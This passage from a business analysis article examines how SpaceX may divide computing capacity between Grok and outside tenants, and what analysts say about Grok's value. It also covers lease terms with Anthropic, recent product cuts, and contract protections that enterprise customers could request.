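How much computing power Grok will get is uncertain. Lange quotes Musk as expecting "maybe 10%" to go to training Grok. Musk has also described an even split between SpaceX's own products and outside customers. If both statements hold, around 40% would be left for running Grok, Cursor and SpaceX's other products, which would be a serious commitment to their users. The financial forecast from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, instead assumes that SpaceX rents out half of the capacity it adds in 2027 and gives the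 rest to the Grok and Cursor teams for training. SpaceX hasn't promised to divide it this way.

Percentages can also mislead because the total is growing so fast that a tenth of next year's chips may be more than Grok's training uses today. 凤凰网's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that SpaceX will receive 20% to 40% of the 72-processor racks that Nvidia ships in 2027. According to the article, Musk is gathering chips far faster than SpaceX needs them and urgently needs more big tenants. Without them, SpaceX would have plenty of chips for Grok but less money to develop it. Business customers would probably be best off if SpaceX rented out enough capacity to pay for Grok and kept enough to run it.

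### How Owens and Moffett's firm see it

Nicolas Owens, who covers SpaceX for the investment research firm Morningstar, thought before the share offering that Grok hardly affected the company's value. Morningstar's *When Unicorns Fly* (2026), by Owens and three colleagues, does not count Grok's developer among the leading AI labs. They modelled a range of outcomes for Grok, none of which meaningfully changed their valuation of the AI business. They thought the value lay in keeping the data centers busy and perhaps later in putting computers into orbit.

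Their main reason was that businesses can change models easily. A company that builds its own agent usually also builds the prompts, tools, memory and tests around it, so replacing the model mostly means changing the code that calls it. Many companies design their systems this way on purpose, because today's best model may not be the best next year. Grok therefore has to keep up with its main rivals to retain customers, and Owens and colleagues saw no significant performance advantage over them.

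For customers, though, this ease of switching is reassuring. If the distributor can replace Grok in a week, it loses little when SpaceX drops the product. This applies best to customers who buy Grok through the API. A team that has spent a year teaching a Grok Bot its job would have much more to rebuild, because the Bot's memory is stored on SpaceX's computers. Morningstar acknowledges that AI vendors may develop services like this that make it harder for customers to leave.

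The Morningstar report also praises Musk's managers for closing projects that don't work, and gives Tesla's abandoned plans for small-car factories as an example. Investors like that discipline, but it worries a company about to build its customer service around Grok. Musk was set to hold about 85% of the votes after the offering, so other shareholders could do little to keep the business software going if he loses interest in it.

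*One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (Owens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) valued SpaceX's shares at $63, less than half the $135 offer price, and forecast AI revenue of $15.7 billion for 2026. If fourth-quarter AI revenue matches the third quarter's, SpaceX will have brought in about $17.7 billion from AI in the last three quarters of the year alone. The revenue forecast was therefore too low, but their low opinion of Grok's importance has held up better, because most of the extra revenue came from renting out data centers, which Owens and colleagues had told investors to watch.

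MoffettNathanson, the research firm that Craig Moffett co-founded, was also cautious, but its rating is weaker evidence about Grok. SatNews' *MoffettNathanson Initiates Cautious “Neutral” Coverage on Post-IPO SpaceX Valuations* (2026) reports that the firm published 93 pages in July and set a target price of $131. XTB described this as the only notably cautious view among mostly positive ratings and attributed it to uncertainty. Its figures imply that the shares were trading at around $150, so MoffettNathanson thought them somewhat overpriced. But the target covers rockets and Starlink as well as AI, so someone could agree with it and still expect SpaceX to support Grok for twenty years.

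Sriram reported in July that several more optimistic brokerages saw the Cursor purchase as a sign that SpaceX was committed to enterprise software and could earn money from both the applications and the chips that run them. Yet analysts broadly expected data centers on the ground to drive SpaceX's growth for the rest of the decade. Both groups were advising investors on whether to buy shares, and shareholders can profit even if SpaceX neglects its software customers.

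### SpaceX's replies

SpaceX's finance chief has answered the worry about chips by saying that the lease contracts let the company reclaim capacity with 90 days' notice if Grok suddenly needs more (Fortune, 2026). But Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, warned Fortune that customers who find cheaper capacity can use the 90-day clause too.

Musk seems relaxed about the possibility of Anthropic not renewing its leases with SpaceX. In November, posts on X claimed that Anthropic wouldn't extend them past the middle of 2027, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen. On 28 November, he added that Google had shown interest in renting more, 凤凰网 reports.

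The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help a partner who deploys Grok this winter. Anthropic's contracts don't allow either side to leave before April, so until then Grok can use only the chips SpaceX has kept or adds. Even then, the clause lets SpaceX leave but doesn't require it to. If Musk decides by revenue per GPU, he will take chips back for Grok only when Grok can earn more from them than a tenant would pay.

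Musk's priorities have also changed quickly before. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that he was at first reluctant to rent out chips, but by the summer SpaceX was discussing a lease with Microsoft. His priorities could shift again, either back toward Grok or further away from it.

SpaceX's other reply concerns the cuts themselves, whose aim it described in a company memo as matching resources to business priorities. There is evidence that those priorities include business customers, although the phrase could be a polite name for cost-cutting. According to 钛媒体, people familiar with the matter said resources were shifting to AI coding tools and Grok Bot, the two products that partners are most likely to install. SpaceX was already moving that way in July, when Cursor described Grok 4.5 as designed for long tasks in areas such as software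 engineering, legal analysis and finance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

The choice of team fits this reading too. Musk had said in October that Grok Bot would use Midjourney for images, so SpaceX may have decided to get pictures from a specialist and put its own effort into office work. Most companies that want an agent to process invoices won't miss a video generator. Even the remark about benchmarks could be good news for these companies, if it means engineers will focus less on test scores and more on what customers pay for.

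The cuts look more like concentration on business products than a retreat from them, but they also show how suddenly SpaceX can drop a product. Grok Imagine stopped being a priority within about a week. An advertising agency that had built its video production on Grok Imagine is also a business customer. It can keep using the product for now, but hardly anyone is left to fix or improve it.

A company considering Grok Bot could protect itself against the same treatment by asking for two contract terms: a year's notice before SpaceX closes the product or sharply reduces its allowance, and the right to export the Bot's instructions and files in a form that another vendor's agent can use. SpaceX might refuse these terms to a customer with 25 users, but it would find it harder to refuse Bain or NTT Data if they asked on behalf of fifty clients.
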